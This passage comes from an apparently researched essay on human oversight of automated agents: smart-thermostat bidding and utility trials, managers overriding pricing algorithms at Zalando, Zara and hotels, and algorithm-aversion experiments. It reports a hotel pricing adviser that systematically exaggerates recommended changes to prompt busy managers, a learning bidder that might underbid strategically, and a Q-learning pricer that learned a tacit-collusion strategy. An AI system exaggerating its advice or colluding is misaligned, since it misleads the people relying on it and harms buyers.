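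Anyone with a thermometer and yesterday's prices can reproduce this bid and see what would have changed it. The owners in the project picked a temperature and one comfort setting from a list, but they did not see the values of k and the limit that the setting fixed. *A Mechanism Design Approach for Coordination of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2015) presents the same arrangement as a convenience because the user only has to state preferences and a controller does the rest. This kind of opacity is easy to fix, since a curious owner could have learned the rule in an evening.

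A rule that owners understand can still be a bad one. If a day of shortages pushes the average price from 12 cents to 30, the thermostat in the same 23.5°C room raises its bid from 15 cents to 33, even though the owner minds the heat no more than before. If the average stays at 12 cents but prices become twice as variable, the bid rises to 18 cents. Hammerstrom and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it kept bids competitive whether prices were high or low. Arlt and colleagues object that such bids rank devices by urgency without showing what the power is worth to the customer. Customers may then want to do something different from what the market has set for them.

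In the Olympic project they could do so only by overriding their settings, which stopped the device from acting as a flexible buyer until the override ended. TESS is meant to be more open, so its designers want bids that match the owner's valuation. If a bid is exactly right, the owner has no reason to undo the result. On this theory, an override is evidence that the bid was wrong, and a designer can learn from it.

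Hammerstrom and colleagues found that the bidding homes had moved much of their heating and cooling to the early morning, when electricity was cheapest. The thermostats followed a simple rule and could not forecast prices, but the daily rise and fall of the price was enough to produce a pattern that looked planned.

### When a trained network sets the bid

Arlt and colleagues expected AI bidding agents that learn and forecast to join the markets where household devices buy electricity. They thought the added variety of bidders should steady prices, because devices that all follow one rule tend to react to a price together and make it swing.

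*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Bidding Strategies for Prosumers Trading in Double Auction-Based Transactive Energy Market* (2025) is an example of the newer approach. It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its choices by trial and error to increase a reward. The network bids for a "prosumer", a household that both produces and consumes power, here with solar panels, a battery, and heating and cooling. The researchers still set by hand what energy is worth to the household, based on room comfort and battery charge. A person can therefore read the goal, but not how the network gets from it to a particular bid.

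When the room is already at the desired 22°C, there is no discomfort, so the old formula bids the average, 12 cents. If the log shows that a trained network bid 15 cents instead, there might be a good reason. For example, prices might usually jump at six, so cooling the house early would save money. But the bid might also be a mistake. The log entry looks the same in both cases, so the owner has to wait until six o'clock for even a hint of which it was.

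In the formula, raising the comfort setting k always raises the bid from a room that is too warm. In a network, the setting is one input among many, and moving it towards comfort may not raise every bid unless the designers build that in. An owner can still test the network by giving it the same evening with a different temperature, but each test shows only how it bids in that situation, whereas the formula shows how the bid is set in every situation.

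A network rewarded for buying cheaply may also learn to bid less than the power is worth to the household, because low bids can push the price down. Arlt and colleagues note that the fixed rules of the Olympic project protected its market against such strategic bidding. An owner reading a log of low bids couldn't easily tell this strategy from modest demand, and might not object on finding out, though the neighbours might.

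### What the trials measured

Kiesling, who worked on the Olympic project, reports in Knowledge Problem that the average household in it saved roughly 10% over the year, and that those whose devices bid in the market saved more. The project funded the accounts that the savings came from, so they don't show what a utility could afford to pay.

Later results are less encouraging. Brandon and co-authors installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes and found little evidence of energy savings over 18 months (*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, 2022). Engineers had predicted savings by assuming that people would leave the device alone, and the researchers attributed the shortfall to how people used their thermostats.

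The most recent large trials come from ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago. In the first, which ran from February to September 2025, the company Optiwatt managed the home charging of 1,292 electric vehicles (ComEd, 2026). Its software cut charging in the most expensive hours of the day by 45% compared with the same cars' earlier charging. But owners who paid hourly prices saved only about $6 each over seven months, and about a third of them saved nothing. Most had already been charging overnight. The trial cost $798 per participant and produced about $9 in savings.

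A second trial had a stronger design. From July to October 2025, ComEd let Optiwatt adjust 1,308 thermostats and 383 cars or chargers in 994 households that paid hourly prices (ComEd, 2026). Households rotated at random through a control group, each spending every fourth week with the software's price adjustments off. The homeowner in the first section would need a similar comparison to know the real saving.

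The software again moved car charging to cheaper times, cutting it by 54% in the most expensive hours. Cooling fell by 10% in those hours. The thermostats let the house get one degree Fahrenheit warmer when power cost between 8 and 14 cents and two degrees warmer above 14 cents, but they rarely made these adjustments because prices stayed below 8 cents about 90% of the time. Over the whole trial, the software cut electricity bills by an average of 18 cents per thermostat and $2.61 per car.

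The software's daily adjustments saved 18 cents over a summer, too little for an owner to notice on the bills. Larger savings came from twelve afternoons of forecast peak demand, when the software cut cooling by 29%. The reductions on those afternoons lower a charge on the following year's bill by about $7 per thermostat and $12 per car. Most of the benefit therefore arrives months after the decision, in a charge that also depends on many other things. The owner can check that the house was two degrees warmer in July but can hardly check how much money that saved. Reading the thermostat's log to check the daily adjustments isn't worthwhile either, because a minute of the owner's time is worth more than those adjustments save in a season.

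Another utility, AEP Ohio, dealt with the problem differently when it ran a five-minute market for households in 2013. *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014), a conference paper on the market, reports that customers had a guarantee that their annual bill would be no higher than under the ordinary flat rate. They didn't need to understand the bidding to know the worst it could do to their bill. Jensen and Meckling would call this bonding. The guarantee limits only the financial loss, and a family's house could still be too warm on a hot evening.

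None of these trials fully tests McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin's argument. The Olympic thermostats bid in a market but didn't learn, and ComEd's software followed prices without submitting bids that helped set them. The trials show that automatic control can shift demand, and they provide some evidence about how owners react. They don't establish the claim that learning agents will bring households better results along with less understanding, though it is plausible.

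### Why owners step in, and why they leave

Overrides seem to be uncommon. In a 2012 trial described in the *FirstEnergy Consumer Behavior Study*, a utility raised some customers' thermostats by three degrees for four or six hours on hot days. Customers could cancel this by pushing a button, but relatively few did. ComEd also reports relatively few overrides in its charging trial.

Owners had little occasion to object to charging that happened while they slept, so their not objecting may not mean that they trusted the software. Some people may also have wanted to intervene and struggled to do it. In the survey at the end of the charging trial, the most common complaint was difficulty overriding the app's settings, named by 14% of respondents.

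Owners could also leave the charging trial, and 23% of the vehicles dropped out, mostly in the first couple of months, even though their owners would have received another $50 for finishing. ComEd reports that some participants didn't understand why their cars charged when they did, especially when prices were volatile or changed with the seasons, and that this contributed to some of the departures. This is the most direct evidence in these trials that opacity affects adoption, though it doesn't show how many people left for that reason. The departures also suggest that a low override rate can be misleading, because the most dissatisfied owners may have already left. The survey in which 68% of participants said they were very satisfied has the same limitation, since it covered only those who had stayed.

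Owners who override a thermostat may distrust the software, or they may trust it completely and just want a cooler room. In the second ComEd trial, overriding for comfort would have cost almost nothing. The thermostats reduced demand in the most expensive hours by an average of 0.03 kilowatts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an owner who cancelled an hour of this gave up about half a cent. ComEd estimates that larger temperature changes could roughly double the reduction in demand, but would still save an owner less than a dollar over the trial period. It warns that they could also lead more owners to override the thermostats or drop out.

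The Olympic project offers an example of a preference that owners hadn't stated. Some of its comfort settings let a house heat up beyond the desired temperature when power was cheap. If an owner asks for 20°C and allows up to 22°C, with k at 2 and σ at 3 cents as before, a price 3 cents below average raises the thermostat's target to 21°C. Prices were lowest in the middle of winter nights, so houses became warmer then. Hammerstrom and colleagues report that several participants objected, and that the project advised them to choose settings without this feature. The thermostats had followed the chosen settings, but the participants hadn't understood those settings well. Also, few people asked to name a comfortable temperature would probably think to add that they like a cool bedroom.

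In a reply to a reader on Knowledge Problem, Kiesling describes becoming more hopeful about such cases because, even if people can't tell an agent everything they want in advance, they can set some parameters, see what happens and adjust. The overheated bedrooms fit this account well, since the owners noticed the problem, complained and could switch to another setting.

This kind of correction fixes settings that make people uncomfortable, but the charging trial shows that it misses settings that cost them money without their noticing. According to ComEd, most drivers had more flexibility than they had entered in the app. An owner might, for example, ask for a full battery by six when half a battery by eight would do. The software followed the stricter request and missed chances to charge more cheaply. Drivers have little reason to override an agent that has the car ready too early, so the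 mistake can last for years.

In the second trial, the software also made small errors that owners had no sign of. It sometimes delayed charging for so long that cars were still drawing power between five and seven in the morning, when prices had begun to rise, but the cars were charged by breakfast. ComEd suggests that the price forecast may have been at fault.

This makes trust harder to test than McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin's proposal might suggest. They aim for warranted trust, but a designer who measured only enrolment and satisfaction could raise both with a pleasant app and a $50 bonus, whether or not the trust was warranted. A better test would measure calibration, meaning whether owners step in more often on nights when the software does badly than on other nights. It would also measure whether warning them that the price forecast is uncertain helps them do so.

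Researchers could also test how much of the problem is distrust. During the second trial, Optiwatt responded to participants' feedback by adding app messages that gave reasons for its actions and by displaying its target temperature more clearly. Reported attrition was low, but every household in this trial paid hourly prices, and customers on hourly prices had already been more satisfied in the first trial. The new features were also added partway through without a comparison group, so ComEd could not isolate their effect. A future trial could make the same temperature changes in all households but show the reasons to a random half. If that half overrode the agent less or stayed in the trial longer, the difference would be due to understanding rather than temperature.

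## Retail and hotel managers who can overrule a pricing algorithm

A manager at a fashion retailer who overrides a pricing algorithm can change the price of thousands of dresses in a dozen countries, whereas overriding a thermostat for an hour may cost a homeowner half a cent. Companies therefore have good reason to find out whether managers' overrides make money, and a few have run experiments to test this.

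### The sale nobody saw

Suppose an algorithm prices a pair of boots at €80, a manager cuts the price to €60, and the shop sells 50 pairs that week. The shop can't tell whether the cut helped, because it doesn't know how many pairs it would have sold at €80, a price no customer saw.

The value of a company's overrides, V, is the average difference they make in the cases where managers override:

V = average of (profit at the manager's price − profit at the algorithm's price)

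The company's accounts contain only the profit at the manager's price. The company can't use products that managers left alone to estimate what the algorithm's price would have earned, because managers don't choose which prices to change at random. If they mostly cut the prices of boots that are selling badly, those boots will earn less than other boots even if every cut raises profit. Statisticians can adjust for anything the company recorded, such as last week's sales, but not for unrecorded information the manager may have acted on, such as a conversation at a trade fair.

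*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which outcomes are visible only for the cases somebody selected. If that person, such as a judge, knows more than the records contain, the paper can in general only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that selection is as good as random among cases whose records look alike. For overrides, that assumption would rule out the private knowledge that is supposed to justify them.

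An experiment avoids the problem. Managers propose overrides as usual, and a computer blocks a random half of them. The blocked and allowed cases are alike on average, including in what the managers knew, so the difference in profit between the two groups estimates V. The blocked cases also show how the algorithm performs when nobody corrects it.

### Blocking overrides at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando ran two such experiments, which Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Three of the four authors worked for the company. Every week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit the size of the discount and how far a price can move in a week.

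Each category manager looks after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and sees the algorithm's price and can lower it further. Other managers approve these discounts in batches that can include thousands of products, checking only that the overall level suits the country. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue.

Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they give a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary the discount by country. An average category has about 39,000 products, so setting every price by hand for every country would be impractical.

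To limit the risk, Zalando began with overrides that it expected to do harm. Its software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and the researchers ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half, which included 32,897 products in 12 countries. Zalando grouped similar products into clusters and, for 15 days, blocked all the overrides in a random half of the clusters. It randomised whole clusters so that shoppers switching between similar products would distort the comparison less. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their proposals to it.

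The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time Zalando blocked overrides regardless of their rank. The table shows the effects of blocking in both experiments, with a 95% margin of error for profit.

| Products | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (lower-ranked overrides only) | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% (±58) |
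| Second experiment, all products | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7% | −3.6% (±5.5) |
| Second experiment, overridden products | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (±17) |
| Overridden products, lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (±19) |
| Overridden products, higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% (±22) |

In the first experiment, the managers' discounts had sold a lot of clothes at prices that earned very little. The 237% looks so large partly because it is measured against a small profit. With the discounts in force, one half of these products made a profit on average and the other half made a loss, so the profits and losses partly cancelled out.

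In the second experiment, blocking every override had no statistically significant effect on profit, but overrides may still have made a difference. For the overridden products, the results are consistent with blocking having any effect from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise. The central estimate is a fall, which suggests that the managers' overrides helped. The ranking explains much of this uncertainty, because the average combines higher-ranked overrides that clearly raised profit with lower-ranked ones that probably reduced it.

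The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. Blocking overrides raised profit by 237% in the first experiment but by a statistically insignificant 11% in the lower-ranked half of the second, which contains the same kind of override. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. The small profit base in the first experiment probably explains some of it, and blocking also raised prices about twice as much there. Both experiments were also too short to follow the unsold clothes to the end of the season, when Zalando might have had to discount them anyway.

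### Deciding which overrides to block

These results suggest that Zalando should use the ranking to block only the lower-ranked overrides. Suppose the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves each earn €100 with the overrides in place. Using the second experiment's estimates, blocking all overrides would earn €68 + €111 = €179, allowing them all would earn €200, and blocking only the lower-ranked half would earn €211. The extra €11 is well within the margin of error, so the evidence for allowing the higher-ranked overrides is stronger than the evidence for blocking the lower-ranked ones. Using the ranking would take little extra work, since Zalando already makes the predictions.

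The company's algorithm uses forecasts to choose the most profitable price, yet those same forecasts can identify overrides that beat it. Huelden and colleagues believe this is because guardrails limit the algorithm's choices and may rule out a deep discount even when it has the highest forecast profit. The guardrails are there because forecasts can be badly wrong about prices far from those the company has tried. If a fashion expert independently proposes a deep discount that the forecast also supports, the company has more reason to trust it.

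The ranking is therefore also a poor way to find what managers know that is missing from the forecast. If a manager hears that a style of boot is about to go out of fashion and tries to discount it, the forecast will still predict good sales at full price. The discount will then rank near the bottom, and the company will block it.

Managers may have made some of the overrides because they distrusted an opaque algorithm rather than because they knew fashion. In interviews, category managers confirmed that they may distrust the algorithm because they can't see how it reaches a price. Nobody has measured how many overrides this distrust causes, or whether those overrides are worse than the others.

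### Car parts that the buyers wanted to keep

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose managers had knowledge of this kind. Its algorithm uses local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to flag underperforming parts for removal from a store's shelves. It doesn't set prices. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company's buyers rejected more than half of the proposed removals.

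To test whether the buyers were right to overrule the algorithm, the company followed their decisions in some stores and the algorithm's in a random selection of others for 12 months. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market and still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

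A new part has no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask suppliers about demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees early demand for a part well before an independent shop does. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers often share such information.

The retailer could therefore sort overrides by the age of the product and accept them mainly for new products. This rule needs no forecast, so the retailer can use buyers' knowledge that a ranking like Zalando's would miss. The researchers also suggest letting buyers choose which products the company stocks and having the algorithm distribute them among the stores. Buyers would then make the decisions that their contacts can inform, without having to judge billions of combinations of part, car and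 store.

### Zara's old rule

The clothing chain Zara's algorithm for pricing clearance stock raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it when the company introduced it more widely. Zara had expected them to follow the algorithm's advice without being told to, because their pay depended on the revenue it was designed to maximise. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what the managers did instead.

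In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61% of the recommended prices, and managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4%. When they disagreed, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the managers' median choice was to cut it by almost 20%.

Before the algorithm, managers followed a rule of thumb. They cut a price if the stock would otherwise last beyond the end of the sale, or if they wanted to merge two price groups and have one fewer price to set. This rule can lose money. If a shop can sell 80 of its 100 coats at €40 or all of them at €30, it takes €3,200 at the higher price and €3,000 at the lower one. A manager can easily see the 20 unsold coats, but not the €200 lost by cutting the price.

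Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found signs that managers were still following the old rule. For each extra week the stock was due to last, managers in own-store countries were 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject the recommended price, and franchise managers were 1.0 points more likely. This effect can explain only part of the disagreement, because ten extra weeks would add only nine or ten points, and managers rejected between 39% and 54% of recommendations.

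Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. Own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation with each additional price they had to set within a product group, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The evidence for the franchises is weaker. A busy manager may return to a familiar shortcut or accept the recommendation without checking it, so a company can't infer from a rise in acceptance that managers have come to trust the algorithm.

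Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that when managers accept a recommended price, nobody sees what they would have chosen alone. The managers may have had the same price in mind, or they may have changed their minds on seeing the recommendation.

Zara then tried to draw managers' attention away from the stock. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score to the screen, calculated as clearance revenue divided by what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. This had no significant effect on acceptance. A year later, Zara also showed managers their score for the same product group and week in the previous year. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store countries.

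The first change probably failed because a score of 43 means little to someone who doesn't know whether 43 is good. The second change, which worked, gave managers a better measure of results but told them nothing about how the algorithm chose a price.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. The comparison is valid only if acceptance in franchise and own-store countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Acceptance rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had accepted least before the second change and fell by 5 points among those who had accepted most. Some of that pattern would have appeared even without the change, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average. Revenue scores improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things may have changed over those years.

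### Hotels that rarely change a price

Pricing was a regular part of the job for the managers at Zalando and Zara, but in a small family hotel it takes up only a little of the week. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studies nine European hotels with about 50 rooms each, all clients of a company that recommends prices. The data include almost six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices over about 14 months, and some 60,000 bookings.

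The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but the manager changed the price only about once every 35 days. In the main sample, 84% of those price changes copied the recommendation exactly. Logging in and thinking about a price takes time, so the copied changes don't by themselves show that managers trusted the algorithm, nor do the days without a change show that they ignored it.

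Garcia and colleagues build a model around this cost. Profit falls with the square of the distance between the actual price p and the best price p*:

profit = highest possible profit − η(p − p*)²

where η is a constant that sets how costly a mistake is. The best price, expressed as a percentage change from the current one, is the sum of three pieces of information:

p* = x + y + z

The algorithm uses information x, which comes from bookings, competitors' prices, weather and events. The manager can recall information y as soon as they think about the room, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave, and can find further information, z, with more effort. When the manager sees a recommendation, they can leave the current price in place without giving it any thought. Otherwise they think about it, recall y, and either accept the recommendation with a click or work out z and type in their own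 price.

The company that designs the algorithm also wants the hotel to earn more, because it advertises its clients' results to attract customers. But it doesn't bear the cost of the manager's time, so it would like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile. It can encourage this by exaggerating. In the model, the algorithm recommends a change of

r = x ÷ λ

An honest adviser would have λ = 1. The estimate for the nine hotels together is 0.83, so the algorithm recommends an increase of about 12% when its information justifies 10%.

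Exaggerating a recommendation can reduce the average loss if it makes the manager more likely to act. Suppose, ignoring y and z, that the right change is 10% and the algorithm recommends 12%. The squared error is 10² = 100 if the manager does nothing and 2² = 4 if they copy the recommendation. If an honest recommendation of 10% would get the manager to act half the time, the average loss would be 50. Recommending 12% gives a lower average loss as long as the manager acts on it at least 52.1% of the time.

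In the model, managers know how much the adviser exaggerates on average, but the adviser still exaggerates. If the adviser switched to honest recommendations without telling anyone, managers would read a recommended 10% as 8.3% and be even less likely to act. Busy managers also continue to copy exaggerated recommendations, because correcting them takes time.

The evidence for exaggeration comes from prices that managers typed in themselves. When the recommendation had moved by 1%, these prices moved by only 0.72% on average. Part of this gap arises because managers mostly type in a price when their own information contradicts the recommendation. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate exaggeration of about 20%, compared with 39% without the adjustment, with λ ranging from 0.60 to 0.93 at individual hotels. They found no sign that the recommendations were too high or too low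 overall, so the algorithm seems to exaggerate increases and decreases alike.

However, the researchers didn't have access to the algorithm. They observed that managers acted as if it overreacted, and they assumed in their model that the managers were right. Managers who wrongly thought it overreacted might have set similar prices.

### What the hotels might gain from automation

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to compare ways of setting prices. They measured each against the loss a hotel would suffer if it never changed a price. The existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of that loss. Full automation would avoid 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel.

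Under full automation, the share of the loss that a hotel avoids equals the share of the variation in the best price that comes from x, the information available to the algorithm. Managers could in principle discover the remaining 64% to 96% of the variation. Automation still does better in the model because managers so rarely have time to use what they could find out. If they had enough time and good enough information, the hotel would do better with a manager in charge.

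About 80% of the gain from automation comes from changing prices more often. Another 10% comes from ending the exaggeration, and the last 10% from saving the effort of processing information. Automation would therefore help even if the algorithm kept exaggerating. At the hotel with the most to gain, it would avoid 33% of the loss with the exaggeration and 36% without it.

The 36% is the share of the loss from mispricing that would be avoided, not an increase in profit. Because η cancels out of the calculation, the figure doesn't show how many euros are at stake. It also comes from a simulation, since none of the hotels handed over control of its prices for the study. A hotel could automate only some price changes. Garcia and colleagues mention pricing companies whose software makes changes within an agreed range and requires approval for changes outside it. This could capture much of the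 benefit of speed while leaving the manager to consider unusual prices.

### Why exaggerated advice is harder to read

Suppose a manager sees a recommended price increase of 12%. If λ is 0.93, the algorithm's information supports an increase of about 11%, but if λ is 0.60, it supports only about 7%. The screen doesn't show λ, so the manager has to infer it from experience with the algorithm. Even a list of reasons for the increase, such as a festival and a sold-out competitor, wouldn't show how much the algorithm had scaled it up.

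The hotel's records also become harder to interpret. A manager who changes a recommended 12% to 10% may fully agree with the algorithm's information and only be removing the exaggeration, but a report on overrides would count the change as disagreement. The report would also count a manager as agreeing if she copied the 12% because guests were waiting at reception, even if she thought it was too high.

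Managers were also more likely to copy large changes in the recommendation than small ones. When the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, 95% of the price changes matched it exactly. In the model, only managers with time to think notice a small change, while a large one also gets the attention of busy managers, who take the quickest option and copy it. So the adviser can prompt managers to act by exaggerating, but many of them will have little time to judge the advice.

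The vendor and the hotel both want higher profits, unlike in earlier sections, where software served its vendor at the user's expense. The distortion arises only because one party is short of time. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary of the study from one author's employer, suggests that the same distortion could occur wherever a person can easily do nothing, including in medicine and probation, though the hotel data don't test this.

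### Overrides become training data

An override can also affect later recommendations, because many pricing algorithms learn from the sales that follow. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models holiday rentals whose final price is the algorithm's recommendation with some probability and the human's preferred price otherwise. If the human always overrides the recommendation, the algorithm gets no data on how its own prices would have done.

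Overrides sometimes improve the algorithm by giving it new data. If it has always charged €100 for a room, it has no data on demand at €120. A manager who tries €120 may lose a booking that night but provide data that improves pricing for years. Once the algorithm has data on demand at many prices, another night at €120 adds little, and an override is useful mainly if it corrects a mistake.

CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang. They conclude that early overrides are valuable because the algorithm learns from them, and later ones because they correct its errors. They also conclude that a human and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the human's judgment is different enough to add information without being too biased.

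Overrides can also distort an algorithm's estimate of demand. Suppose a manager charges €150 whenever there is a local festival that isn't in the software's data, and the hotel fills up each time. The software may then underestimate how much high prices put guests off, and charge too much on an ordinary Tuesday. Recording the reason for each override would take the manager a few seconds and help prevent this.

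The value V defined at the start of this section leaves out these later effects, as do Zalando's two-week experiments. Selective blocking may therefore have a drawback that they miss, because Zalando's ranking would block the overrides that are forecast to do badly. If the forecast is wrong, sales under those overrides would be the most useful data for correcting it.

### Knowledge, habit or lack of time

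An override is most likely to reflect private knowledge when the company's data don't yet cover the matter, as with the new car parts. Even then, it improves on the algorithm's decision only if that knowledge outweighs the algorithm's advantages. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* examined a car lender whose local sales staff could adjust loan prices. Their adjustments raised profit by about 11%, but the study estimates that a central, data-driven system could have raised it by up to 20% more.

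A manager can also improve on an algorithm without any private information. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) considers an algorithm that assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand. For example, it may fit a straight line when sales collapse above €100. An analyst can then do better by picking the price that has earned the most so far. Such overrides should become less common once somebody fixes the model.

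Overrides made out of habit are easier to recognise, because an outsider can predict them without special knowledge of the product. Zara's managers cut prices when stock was due to last too long, and Zalando's gave every country the same discount. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's study of a company that sells aluminium to other businesses, tested a way to separate habit from knowledge. It modelled each salesperson's past pricing and showed that person the model's price during live sales. Profit rose, even though the model lacked the salesperson's private information. The model used only the salesperson's own pricing policy, so the improvement came from applying that policy more consistently.

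If managers don't override at all, that alone says little about whether they agree. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers the power to set prices. They didn't start to use it until two months later, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Hospitality Net's *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it*, a trade commentary that offers no data, claims that hotels accept almost every recommendation because a manager who overrides one and turns out to be wrong will have to explain it. The nine hotels suggest a simpler reason, which is that managers were busy. (Programmers who approve a coding agent's actions all day face the related problem of approval fatigue.)

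A company could test whether lack of time keeps managers from overriding the algorithm by making overrides quicker for a random group of them, for instance with a button that applies half of the recommended change. If those managers started to override much more often, their earlier acceptance of the recommendations had not meant that they agreed. The company could then block some of the new overrides at random to see whether they were better than the algorithm's prices.

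Few companies could run the second test alone. Zalando had 2.7 million daily observations of overridden products and still couldn't tell whether blocking all overrides raised or lowered profit. A 50-room hotel can't match that precision, but the company that advises it serves hundreds of hotels and could pool their results.

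## A laboratory market where people choose whether to let an algorithm set prices

The managers at Zalando and the nine hotels worked with algorithms that their companies had already adopted. Psychologists have mostly studied the earlier decision of whether to rely on an algorithm at all. Their best-known finding is that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger.

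### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same details from the students' applications. Some participants first watched the model predict the results of 15 students and learned the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

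People's errors in this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, but participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. The same happened when participants ranked US states by airline traffic, where people's errors were almost twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person at work saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err reliably lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing a person make larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in the person.

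In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. They asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks in mathematics and told them that a model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, 32% used it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% used it, and they moved its predictions by less than 5 percentiles on average. In a later experiment, people were just as willing to use the model when they could make only tiny adjustments. People who could adjust the predictions did better overall because more of them used the model and their adjustments did little harm.

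### People who prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found the opposite tendency. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. Participants who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

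The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, although its participants who had not seen the model perform chose the model more often than they chose a human. They also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

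Two large reviews suggest that whether people prefer AI or humans depends heavily on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need a personal touch. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. An MIT Sloan article about the review says people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, so they may prefer it for pricing too. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average aversion to AI that was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones.

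People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared obvious errors with equally large ones that are harder to notice. People avoided the algorithm more after obvious errors, and they reacted similarly to a human who made such errors. The owner of an opaque agent may therefore drop it after an obvious mistake but keep it after a subtle one that does more harm.

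How much a price earns depends on what competitors charge, whereas in most of these experiments an algorithm's prediction was equally good regardless of what others decided.

### Two sellers and sixty buyers

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) built a small laboratory market. Two participants sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, to 60 simulated buyers. In each round, both choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Every buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is 4 or less. If the prices are equal, each seller gets 30 buyers.

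Two sellers who both charge 4 split the 60 buyers and earn 4 × 30 = 120 each. But either could cut its price to 3, take all 60 buyers and earn 180. Undercutting stops being profitable only when both charge 2 or less, so competition in a single round should push prices down to that level. Sellers who meet repeatedly can earn more if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. When sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

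The 300 participants each played five games, with a random draw of rival before each one. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, which makes a game last 20 rounds on average. The researchers divided the participants equally among three groups:

- In the group without an algorithm, participants set every price themselves.
- In the full-delegation group, participants could hand over pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and could not take it back until the next.
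- In the advice group, participants could choose at the start of each game to receive the algorithm's recommendations, and could override any of them.

### What the algorithm had learned

The algorithm came from Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It tries different prices and revises the estimates according to what it earns. This one had trained in simulated markets against other algorithms, and nobody had told it to cooperate with them. It ended up with a strategy that fits in four lines:

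1. Charge 4 in the opening round.
2. If both sellers charged 4 in the last round, charge 4 again.
3. If both charged 1, return to 4.
4. After any other pair of prices, charge 1.

The researchers then stopped the learning, so every participant had access to the same fixed strategy.

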